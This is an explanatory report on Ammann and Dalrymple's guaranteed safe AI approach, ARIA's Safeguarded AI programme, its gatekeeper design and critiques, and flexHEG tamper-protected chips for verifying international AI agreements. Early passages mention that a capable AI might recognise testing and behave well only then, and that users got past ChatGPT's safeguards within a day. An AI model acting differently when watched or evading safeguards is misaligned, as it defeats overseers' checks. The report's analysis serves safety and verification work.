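# Nora Ammann and David "davidad" Dalrymple on hardware-enabled guarantees for AI

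## Who Ammann and Dalrymple are, and what guaranteed safe AI means

Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who publishes under the name "davidad", work on ways to prove claims about AI systems, so that outsiders don't have to take a developer's word for them. Each in turn has led Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme that aims to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. Both have also argued, partly in a personal capacity, for security hardware on AI chips that could prove what the chips have computed, or stop them from computing certain things. They hope such hardware could let rival states keep an agreement on AI without trusting each other.

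### The programme and its two directors

Safeguarded AI is a £59m programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government agency that uses the working method of ARPA, the American defence research agency. ARIA hires Programme Directors from outside, usually for three years with a possible two-year extension, and expects each to define a research goal and fund teams to pursue it. In April 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) announced that its researchers would lead two of nine newly funded teams. One of the two set out to check automated business processes against safety benchmarks using PRISM, a tool for verifying probabilistic models.

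Dalrymple is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter before joining ARIA. He set out the programme's plan in February 2024, in the first version of the thesis that ARIA publishes for each programme. Dalrymple (2024), *Safeguarded AI*, is a slightly later version. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, later joined to advise on the science (ARIA, *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director*). Dalrymple handed over to Ammann after almost three years in charge, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (30 April 2026). He stayed on as Technical Advisor.

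Ammann came from research on intelligence in general. From 2021 she ran PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, which brings AI researchers together with neuroscientists and physicists. She co-founded it, according to both her own account in *New Executive Team & Board* ("co-founding and leading PIBBSS since 2021") and *Nora Ammann*, her profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. ARIA's biography says she "founded" it. She left to become Technical Specialist under Dalrymple, and by ARIA's account she was in effect running the programme alongside him before she took over.

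Ammann's position at the end of 2026 is a little unclear. In mid-October, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page still listed her as Programme Director. By 23 November, the page's team list no longer included her, though the page still carried the notice of her appointment and named Dalrymple as Technical Advisor.

### The definition

The idea behind the programme is called guaranteed safe AI. The name and definition come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a May 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. The paper has seventeen authors, including Ammann, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

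They begin by objecting that AI companies mostly judge a model's safety by testing it, often with hired "red-teamers" who look for ways to make it misbehave. Testing can find failures, but it cannot show that none remain. They point out that OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of release. Testing also relies on the future resembling the test. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, unless other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around it. A capable AI system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

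Aircraft and nuclear power stations have to meet a stricter standard, and the authors want one for AI. On their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system carries a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. It has to cover every potential future effect that bears on safety and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.
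- A **safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable. It encodes how much risk society will tolerate, and the authors would ideally have people settle that by collective deliberation.
- A **verifier** provides the guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that nothing bad can happen, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit which converges on the truth as the verifier gets more computing time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and counts only the top three levels as strong. Ad-hoc testing is at level 1 and automated red-teaming at level 4. At level 8, the verifier can measure, after a finite time, how much of the system's possible behaviour it has yet to cover. Level 9 gives a limit that the true probability of failure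 cannot exceed, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to read and check. Even at level 10, the guarantee holds only relative to the world model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system controls an electricity grid by sending new instructions to a region's generators and batteries every five minutes. The world model describes how the lines and generators respond and how often each piece of equipment fails. It also gives a range for demand, such as 30 to 38 gigawatts at six in the evening, without assigning probabilities to the values within it. The specification requires that the probability of a blackout over the next 24 hours be at most 1 in 10,000. The verifier tries to show that the AI system's plan for the day meets this limit however demand varies within the range. If it succeeds, it issues a certificate that anyone can check; otherwise, the plan does not run.

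The certificate depends on the model's accuracy, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of model errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in any one step, a plan that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, model errors over a day of 288 five-minute steps add at most about 0.00029 to the chance of a blackout. Together with the 0.0001 that the specification allows, this makes the real limit about 1 in 2,600. Most of that comes from model errors, which a better proof would not reduce. Over a year of 105,120 steps, the same ε lets model errors add up to about 10% to the chance of a blackout. Issuing a new certificate every morning would help only if operators also used each day's data to correct the model.

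### The gatekeeper

A guarantee of this kind is useful only if the AI system cannot act without it. In the programme's design, a "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the world passes on only outputs that meet the specification. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the gatekeeper as a system that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing a grid or optimising clinical trials.

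Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, explained the mechanism in a comment on Ammann's early-2025 post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The AI system may compute anything by any means, but it has to provide a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and lets the solution through if the proof is sound. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one. People therefore need to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, but they don't need to understand or trust the AI system.

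Safeguarded AI was meant to show that this could work commercially as well as safely. Its third strand of funding aimed at a gatekeeper that would beat current operations on both performance and reliability in some safety-critical field. ARIA's larger political hope was that proving the method in real industries would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. The programme began to change direction when ARIA (2025) abandoned plans to fund a dedicated team to train specialised AI for the task. In the second version of the thesis, which Ammann wrote as Programme Director in 2026, ARIA called a timely consensus of this kind "less likely".

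### The main objection, and Ammann's reply

Critics have mostly objected to the world model and the specification. Engineers built the grid and know how to simulate it, but a general-purpose AI system acts on a world that includes markets, ecosystems and people. That world may be too complex to model accurately enough to support a guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues raised this objection themselves and gave three answers. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Second, every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and with a world model these are at least written down where others can inspect them. Both points seem right, though neither shows that the resulting guarantees would be strong enough to use. Third, they argued that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough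 to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. That would show that the AI system can predict the world, but the gatekeeper needs a model that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues concede elsewhere in the paper that modelling human behaviour may require sacrificing either accuracy or intelligibility.

The specification has a similar problem. Suppose the rule is that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead forbid advice the chatbot *believes* is harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a neural network. A measurable proxy for harm might work in ordinary conditions and then fail once a capable system starts to optimise against it.

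In her post, Ammann responds to critics in general and names two whose arguments she found most substantive. Andrew Dickson wrote *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Ammann claims less than the word "guaranteed" suggests. She thinks the approach may fail and would not solve every risk from AI, but that it still deserves serious investment.

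On world models, Ammann answers that a model can be true without being precise, which is technically called a sound overapproximation. For example, a model might assume only that tomorrow's temperature will be below 50 degrees. If it is, anything proved from that assumption holds. The demand range in the grid example works the same way. The modeller only has to set bounds that reality stays within, not predict exactly what will happen. Ammann would also add monitoring while the system runs, so that if measurements start to contradict the model, the AI system shuts down or a trusted backup takes over.

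Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop where the position paper took shape and had turned down co-authorship, was not persuaded. In a comment under the post he called it "risible" to claim that "non-vacuous" overapproximations are feasible. A vacuous model, which allows that anything might happen, is sound and easy to write, but no plan would pass the verifier. The boundaries have to include everything that could really happen and still be narrow enough for the model to be useful. The approach is supposed to cover AI systems capable of manipulating the people who talk to them, so another commenter, who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis, asked Ammann to sketch such boundaries for human psychology, though it is hard to see what that sketch would look like.

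Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring is how operators would learn that it wasn't. His request for a working demonstration was more reasonable. Another commenter replied that the position paper was less than a year old and that ARIA was already funding projects that would serve as tests. ARIA has since cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications such as grids and put £22m into eight cybersecurity projects, so the first serious test will probably come from software.

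After this exchange, the evidence so far supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. The method looks plausible where people can state the rule exactly and bound the surroundings, but it has little to offer yet for open-ended conversation. Omohundro's example of a DNA synthesiser shows how useful a narrow rule can be. He proposes that a biosafety board list the permitted DNA sequences and that the gatekeeper refuse all others, which leaves the difficult judgement about which sequences are dangerous to the board rather than the machine.

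AI chips are another candidate. In the 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues list tasks that need no elaborate specification, including AI hardware that provably works only in a permitted place, expires after a set time, or has a remote throttle or off switch. They also mention sensors that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. A rule about how many operations a chip may perform requires a model of what an attacker could do to the chip, but no theory of harm or model of human psychology.

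### Their texts on hardware

Ammann and Dalrymple developed this possibility into a proposal for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs: tamper-protected AI chips with an added processor whose rules or checks can change after installation. The main texts are these:

- **August 2024:** a memo on flexHEGs, and an interim report from the team that went on to write the April 2025 report.
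- **February 2025:** Dalrymple's talk *Principles of flexHEG*, at a workshop in Berkeley for people who might build the technology.
- **April 2025:** a three-part report that ARIA commissioned. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, credit the original concept to Dalrymple; he and Ammann are the other two authors of the first part.
- **June 2025:** an essay by Ammann and Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, written in an independent capacity.
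- **August 2025:** Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, written in a personal capacity.

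## The argument that agreements on AI need guarantees in hardware

A safety proof constrains only the developers who choose to use one. If one country lets powerful AI systems act only through verified gatekeepers and its rival does not, the first country bears the burden and both still face the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that solving the technical problem is not enough unless the solutions spread worldwide.

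Developers who do use proofs must also convince outsiders that the proofs apply to the systems they run. A certificate concerns one particular AI system, and someone who cannot see into the data centre cannot tell whether that system is the one running there. Ammann raises this problem in her May 2026 thesis, under the heading "Artifact portability, trust, and privacy". She gives the example of a regulator who receives a company's proof and needs good reason to believe that it pertains to the system in question. She names several fields that bear on the problem, including confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted and protected while a chip works on it. She thinks all of them need further work.

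### How much of the link the authors draw themselves

Ammann and Dalrymple connected proofs with international trust from the start. In the 2024 paper, they and their co-authors argue that proof certificates would help parties who barely trust each other to coordinate, and they compare this with nuclear treaties. One example is an AI system that manages a data centre and must comply with legal caps on computation. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wanted the programme's core software to be free of patent restrictions, partly because he saw it as the platform for a "global assurance mechanism" that would let different actors check certificates from each other's AI systems. These passages rely on certificates, rather than chips, to establish trust.

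Ammann and Dalrymple brought hardware into the argument in their later texts, and applied it more to tests than to proofs. In their essay for the Institute for Progress, they observe that outsiders cannot be confident that a developer ran an evaluation on the model in question, or left the model unchanged afterwards. They propose that the chip should attest to the result. Extending this proposal to safety proofs is this report's reconstruction, though it is a small step. The five premises below all come from their texts, but the order and numbering are this report's.

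A small game in the appendix to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) shows why proofs would leave a problem of trust even if they worked. Two players each choose between safe design and mainstream AI. Dalrymple assumes a 50% chance of an accident with mainstream AI and 0.6% with safe design. A player who chooses safe design has only a 5% chance of winning a race against one who doesn't. An accident is worth 0, and winning with mainstream AI and no accident is worth 1. Each player's expected payoffs are then:

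| | Other player chooses safe design | Other player chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe design** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player chooses mainstream AI** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Safe design is the better choice if the other player also chooses it, and the worse choice otherwise. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Dalrymple hoped that the programme would make safe design attractive enough for the real situation to take this form. But under his payoffs, a player should choose safe design only if the other player is at least 57% likely to do the same. Better proofs could lower that figure by making safe design more valuable, but neither player could use them to find out what the other was doing.

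### Premise 1: penalties after a catastrophe may come too late

Most laws work by punishing people who break them. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, argues that this may fail for AI because a catastrophe could make any later penalty moot. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025), Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse conclude that an agreement has to prevent violations, not just deter them.

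However, a violation would normally come before the catastrophe. A state would first have to train a forbidden model, and rivals who noticed could respond then. They would need to detect the training quickly, but could do so without chips that block the computation. Petrie and colleagues largely accept this. They think an agreement with no formal enforcement could hold through transparency and accountability alone. They would keep enforcement as an option for actors whom deterrence wouldn't stop, such as terrorists who are indifferent to punishment and states powerful enough to resist it.

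### Premise 2: rivals will not hold back without assurance about each other

Two states might both gain from an agreement and still refuse it, because neither can tell whether the other would keep it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse call this the assurance dilemma. As evidence, they cite an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of frontier AI became intolerable. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well.

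This is fairly weak evidence. A politician who opposes a pause for other reasons has an incentive to point at a rival. States may also want to win, or think the risk is small, and verification would change neither. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse claim only that the dilemma "could become" the main obstacle if the dangers become more salient. Petrie and colleagues likewise think a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely unless major states come to believe that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. They argue for starting now because the hardware could take several years to develop, and governments that waited until they wanted an agreement might have no way to check it.

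### Premise 3: nuclear-style inspection transfers badly to AI

Nuclear agreements work partly because uranium is hard to hide and easy to measure. Inspectors can test how far a state has enriched its stock, and weapons need much higher enrichment than power stations. Inspectors can also estimate the state's "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and schedule their visits accordingly.

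AI chips resemble uranium in some respects. They are countable and traceable, and very few companies can make them. But Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out two differences. Computations leave no physical trace, so an inspector looking at a chip cannot tell whether it has been running a weather model or training a forbidden AI system. And new AI capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so nobody can calculate a breakout time. (The 2024 paper's comparison with nuclear treaties survives this, since it concerned the value of verification and not the method.)

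The first difference is real, but inspectors could rely on records instead of traces. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that countries could require reports on data-centre use, and that an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate could harmonise and monitor their rules. This approach is weak because the party under inspection would supply the records. An agency could count the chips and calculate how much computation they could perform, but it would depend on the owner to say what the computation was for.

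The second difference seems overstated, because inspectors could calculate a breakout time for a limit on computation, though not for a limit on what AI systems can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual measure of the computation a run has used). A site with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would need about 290 days to reach the limit. With 100,000 chips it would need 29 days. Inspectors could plan visits around those figures, but they could not calculate how dangerous the resulting model would be, because the relationship between computation and capability is poorly understood.

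Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions of the hardware would need occasional physical inspections, and they do not propose to replace inspectors. They also recommend financial intelligence, conventional spying and rewards for whistleblowers. Governments could put many of these measures in place sooner than new chips.

### Premise 4: no third party is trusted by all major powers

An ideal inspector would see everything in a data centre and report only whether its owner had complied. Discretion would matter as much as honesty, because full openness could give a rival valuable technology and make the race worse. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that every major power would trust with this job, so they want the chip to do it instead.

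But whoever designs or manufactures the chip could build in a backdoor. One reader commented under Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse's essay, "If you were Xi, would you accept this solution?" Aarne and Petrie (2025) address this worry in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the April 2025 report. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. As a remedy, they prefer an open design in which experts from each side justify every choice to the other. If that failed, two blocs could each supply a processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed. A backdoor in one would then be useless without a matching backdoor in the other.

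Aarne and Petrie also say that an international body would eventually have to agree the standard, oversee production, and keep a register of chip factories and large data centres. This is awkward for the premise, because such a body is a trusted third party, so the hardware reduces the need for trust without removing it. The body's work would be less sensitive, and probably easier to give to outsiders, because it would watch factories and count chips without reading anyone's models or training data.

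Petrie and colleagues also concede that simpler methods may make flexHEGs "entirely unnecessary" if the most important states trust each other enough. The full case therefore applies to states that are too suspicious to let inspectors study their data centres but cooperative enough to supervise chip production together. It is unclear how many pairs of rival states meet both conditions.

### Premise 5: software is too easy to tamper with, and zero-knowledge proofs cost too much

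Ammann and Dalrymple consider whether software could provide these guarantees without new hardware. They reject ordinary monitoring because the owner of a machine has many easy ways to interfere with software running on it. Proving the software correct would not be enough. In his talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple says that an American defence research project showed that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs, but only "in the software domain". The 2024 paper notes that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware underneath.

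Cryptography could also be used to verify compliance. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so a developer could in principle prove that a model complied with a rule while keeping the model secret. Nobody would have to trust a special chip. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in June 2025 that the cost would confine such proofs to fairly narrow uses without important breakthroughs. Two months later, Ammann and Dalrymple called them "egregiously expensive" for AI. They acknowledged continual progress but said it came from blockchain applications, which involve vastly less data.

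Neither essay gives a figure for the cost, so this part of the premise is hard to assess. In May 2026 Ammann still listed zero-knowledge proofs among the tools that needed more work to suit the scale of the problem, so the obstacle remained. But if the case for hardware depends on the alternative costing too much, it weakens as cryptographers reduce that cost.

A better argument for hardware, which doesn't depend on cost, is that a zero-knowledge proof covers only the computation a developer chooses to present, so it cannot show that the developer ran nothing else. Petrie and colleagues describe a method called compute accounting that could show this. Chips would issue signed records of all their work, and the total would have to match the data centre's full capacity, which would leave no room for a hidden training run. This works only if outsiders know the data centre exists, so it would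 still need the register and the spies.

Hardware also has weaknesses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which grew out of a workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, describes possible attacks and open research questions for each mechanism it covers. The premise should therefore be read as a claim that tampering with a well-protected chip would be harder than tampering with software, but not impossible.

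### A model of when an agreement would hold

Suppose two powers have signed an agreement and flexHEGs monitor it. Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to ask whether either would gain by cheating. Each side can keep the agreement or secretly break it, and once one side detects a violation, both race without limits. The model has four quantities:

- **U(C)** is the value of keeping the agreement, which they set at 1.
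- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race, so 2 would mean that a state values dominance twice as much as the agreement.
- **P(doom)** is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- **P(W|D)** is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to break the agreement. It is close to 50% if the other side notices at once, and higher if the cheater can build up a lead.

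Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The first side to cheat can therefore expect a payoff of U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1 for both sides.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that U(W) is at most 1.5 and P(doom) at least 10%. At those limits, cheating is worthwhile only if it gives more than a 74% chance of winning. The table shows the threshold for other values.

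| U(W) | P(doom) | P(W\|D) | Expected value of cheating | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 60% | 0.81 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 10% | 80% | 1.08 | No |
| 2 | 10% | 60% | 1.08 | No |
| 2 | 33% | 60% | 0.80 | Yes |
| 2.5 | 10% | 50% | 1.13 | No |

In the first row, a state that keeps the agreement gets 1 and a state that cheats can expect 0.81, so neither state has a reason to cheat. In the second row, slower detection gives the cheater a bigger lead, so cheating becomes worthwhile.

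The last row matters most for the hardware argument. Better verification works mainly by lowering P(W|D), and in this model it cannot lower it below about 50%, where the race is even. If P(doom) is 10%, any state with a U(W) above about 2.2 would cheat even if its rival noticed immediately. Aarne and Petrie say that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount. They choose 1.5 as a compromise between that range and the value for a state that cares little for further gains. Their choice is a judgement about what governments want, which hardware cannot change.

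Their figure for P(doom) is slightly better supported. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie double this because a race without coordination should be more dangerous, and because the survey question left out lesser disasters such as a great-power war. Dalrymple used 50% in his 2024 game. With P(doom) at 50% and U(W) at 1.5, an agreement would be stable even if cheating guaranteed victory.

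Two details in the published versions could mislead a reader. Petrie and colleagues summarise the limits as 75%, 10% and 1.5, but their summary has "at least" 1.5 where the appendix has "at most". Using exactly those three numbers gives 1.0125, which is just unstable. The appendix also states that cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). The correct threshold, from the model's own condition, is 1 − 1/U(W), which is the same only when U(W) is 2. If U(W) is 4 and P(doom) is 30%, the agreement would be stable under the printed rule, although a cheater with an even chance of winning could expect 1.4. This error does not affect the 74% figure.

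Getting a leading state to sign an agreement is harder than stopping evenly matched states from cheating on one. Aarne and Petrie say that a state with an 80% chance of winning might join. Under their example values it would not, because the second row of the table also applies to it. For it to join, P(doom) would have to be about 17% or more, or the weaker side would have to offer concessions that made the agreement worth at least 8% more to the leader.

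The model also helps assess whether chips should block forbidden computations or only report them. Under an agreement that relies on reporting, a rival who spots cheating can respond at once with all its chips, which keeps P(W|D) near 50%. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that found a way around them would be racing against a rival whose chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie conclude that enforcement could make an agreement less stable, which counts against the claim that an agreement must prevent violations. But reporting would leave both sides with large amounts of unrestricted computing power, so a collapse of the agreement could start an extremely fast race.

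Some of the omissions make agreements look safer than they are. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI, so losing should be worth more than 0. In Dalrymple's earlier game it was worth about 0.15 on this scale, which would lower the 74% threshold to 71%. A value of 0.5 would lower it to 61%. A state with a large lead could also spend some of it on safety, which would reduce P(doom) and make cheating more attractive.

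The model also leaves out false alarms. Because it assumes that the agreement collapses as soon as one side detects a violation, a faulty sensor or an innocent but suspicious workload could end it. Real governments would probably investigate first, and Aarne and Petrie expect that much would depend on how well governments handled such cases. Aarne and Petrie also find it plausible that flexHEGs would detect cheating quickly enough to keep the odds below 74%. The model cannot test this because it takes the speed of detection as given, and that speed depends on whether engineers can build a chip that a determined state cannot break without being detected.

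## The proposed chip: what it must do and what formal verification can secure

In his February 2025 talk, Dalrymple defines a flexHEG as hardware that meets a list of requirements, then sketches a design he thinks could meet them.

### The requirements

The list uses three standard terms from information security. Confidentiality means that nobody else can read your data, and integrity means that nobody else can alter it. Availability means that nobody can erase your data or stop you from running a computation.

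A computer's owner would normally want control over its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Dalrymple leaves the first two with the owner and gives a governing authority, which could be one government or several, partial control over availability. The owner must be able to trust that the chip will never help an authority to spy on the work covertly or interfere with it, whatever firmware (the built-in software that operates a device) anyone installs later. The authority can forbid certain computations, and the chip must refuse them even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner. The owner can always crush the machine or slice it open, but what remains should be useless and hold no readable data.

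The authority may restrict the chip only under policies it has disclosed, so it has no secret way to shut down a company's service. Dalrymple makes a small exception for confidential parts of a policy, such as the contents of a test for hacking skills.

The core functions must also work without any outgoing connection. A "data diode" can let data flow in while physically preventing it from flowing out. A chip could still confirm its location by receiving authenticated signals from satellites. This setup protects the owner from firmware that would leak data over an outgoing connection. It also suits anyone running a very dangerous AI system, who would not want a security feature to create a path to the outside world. A company that serves customers over the internet benefits less, because its outgoing traffic would pass through the security hardware, so it would have to rely on inspecting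 the design.

The "flexible" in the name refers to the rules. Dalrymple wants the authority to be able to replace them as often as every ten minutes so that it could respond to an AI emergency. A quorum must sign each change, and it can also change the quorum itself without anyone having to manufacture new chips. For example, the chips could leave the factory accepting rules signed by one government. That government could later sign an update requiring signatures from two out of three allies, and those allies could then sign one requiring five out of seven states, including rivals.

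An update should also be able to ban certain future rules permanently, so that the authority could make promises it could not break. Two months later, Dalrymple and his co-authors judged that early versions probably could not do this. The remaining requirements are that the system work in clusters of any size at little cost, and that its cryptography resist quantum computers, which might arrive while the chips are still in use.

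### How it differs from simpler mechanisms

A flexHEG could perform several simpler security functions, but none of them alone makes a chip a flexHEG. One is a location check, in which the chip exchanges signed messages with a trusted landmark and the delay in the reply sets a maximum distance between them. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The check shows roughly where the chip is, but not what it is computing.

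A chip with an offline licence stops working unless it regularly receives a new signed permit. Petrie and colleagues call this the only reliable kind of remote off switch, because an owner could block a "stop" signal but cannot forge a permit. They call licences discretionary because the authority can refuse one to a particular owner, whereas a ruleset would normally apply to everyone.

Confidential computing comes closest, because it can attest to which software a machine has loaded. However, it does not stop the owner from running other software without checks, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. When they wrote, Nvidia's version for AI chips worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim it could resist sophisticated physical tampering.

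### The six components

The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) splits the device into six components. Dalrymple's talk uses much the same division.

The secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip and the guarantee processor. It contains sensors for heat, movement and electrical disturbance, and could include a conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone damages it. Dalrymple also proposes that it emit electromagnetic and ultrasonic noise to mask leaked signals. Manufacturers have used secure enclosures for more than 20 years to protect small chips that hold cryptographic keys, and IBM and Private Machines sell devices with the highest rating under the US standard.

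AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off up to 1,200 watts of heat and break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware faults. Technicians could not open a sealed enclosure to make repairs. If each enclosure held one chip, they could replace the whole unit, but an enclosure with several chips would need spares inside it.

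When the sensors detect tampering, the self-disabling mechanism wipes the device's secret keys. It can also destroy the chip, for example by permanently setting thousands of tiny fuses spread through its circuits. Petrie and Aarne think that devices used only for verification could do without this mechanism, because the enclosure need only show signs of tampering that inspectors would find later. Destruction matters if the device must keep enforcing a rule against an owner who has openly abandoned the agreement.

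The guarantee processor runs the checks and signs the results. It would be small and open-source, so outsiders could study the design and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. It can also be far less powerful than the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip would be enough for it to repeat a random sample of the calculations and check that the results match.

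The interlock puts the guarantee processor on the path that data and instructions take into and out of the AI chip, so the processor can observe and, if necessary, block them. The processor can then treat the AI chip as a black box, which reduces the need for the chip's manufacturer to share trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne favour building the interlock into the network card that connects the chip to the rest of the data centre, because other companies could make a modified card. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes a later variant, in which an open-source component beneath the chip's memory could observe memory traffic directly.

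The update process installs new rules only if enough authorised parties have signed them. An owner might decline to install an update, so the chip would stop unless it regularly received a licence stating the oldest version it may run. Petrie and Aarne's example, a three-month licence, would let an owner ignore a new rule for up to three months. A ten-minute licence would cut that delay to ten minutes, but a broadcast fault lasting longer than that would stop every chip that depended on it. Neither interval seems to suit both routine changes and emergencies, which may be why the 2024 design makes the interval adjustable.

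Encrypted links allow the guarantee processors to check work that is spread across many chips. A single chip in a large training run appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, and only the movement of data between chips shows what the work is for. The processors encrypt this data so that only approved devices can read it, and attach signed information about how it was produced. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues estimated that encrypting all traffic on an Nvidia H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

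When they published that estimate, a proof of concept was already under way. It used off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The builders meant it as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne outline a $10 million to $100 million project to build a working version compatible with leading AI chips.

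### What formal verification has achieved

Dalrymple is much more confident about protecting the software than the hardware. In software, he says, "the defender just wins" once both attackers and defenders are as capable as they can be. His evidence is HACMS, the project mentioned earlier that the American defence agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017. He also refers to seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. He thinks the remaining work is mostly engineering, such as adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them, and that AI will make such proofs much cheaper.

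HACMS began by letting professional hackers attack several vehicles. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that the hackers found serious weaknesses in all of them within six weeks. They took control of a small quadcopter in flight after crashing its operator's computer. The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, writing much of it in a new programming language designed to prevent memory errors. The result included about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and the researchers proved three things about the system:

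- It is memory safe, which rules out a large class of common attacks.
- It ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches it will eventually get a response from the motor controller.

The hackers tried again for six weeks with the full source code and failed to break in. The researchers later applied the same approach to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. According to DARPA's *HACMS* case study, the hackers were given access to the helicopter's camera system but could not get from there to any other part. The team repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board.

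The results are impressive, but Dalrymple overstates them when he calls such software "completely free of exploitable bugs". Fisher and colleagues claim only that systems built this way would lack many of the kinds of bugs that hackers exploit. A proof rules out only what its specification forbids, and the three properties above do not cover everything an owner might care about. If their assumptions hold, the proofs are better evidence than the failed attacks, which are only tests. Dalrymple and colleagues consider tests weak evidence when AI companies rely on them.

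Those assumptions matter more for a flexHEG than they did for the quadcopter. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to it. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, likewise assumes in its proof that the hardware works to specification, that nobody has tampered with it, and that about 600 lines of low-level code are correct. The likely attacker of a flexHEG is its owner, who has physical access to it, so the software proofs hold only if the enclosure works.

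Dalrymple's example of Nvidia drivers points to another gap. Some devices, including AI chips and network cards, can read and write a computer's memory without going through the main processor. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, developers must verify the drivers for these devices too, or the kernel's security proof no longer applies. The seL4 project also says the kernel's proofs cover only certain platforms and configurations, so a new guarantee processor might need proofs of its own.

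### What it could secure on the chip

Formal verification seems best suited to the guarantee processor's firmware and to the update process. Both could be small, and their rules are easy to state precisely. "Install this update only if at least five of these seven keys have signed it" is a much simpler specification than "do no harm". Petrie and Aarne's outline of the signature check is only a few dozen lines long.

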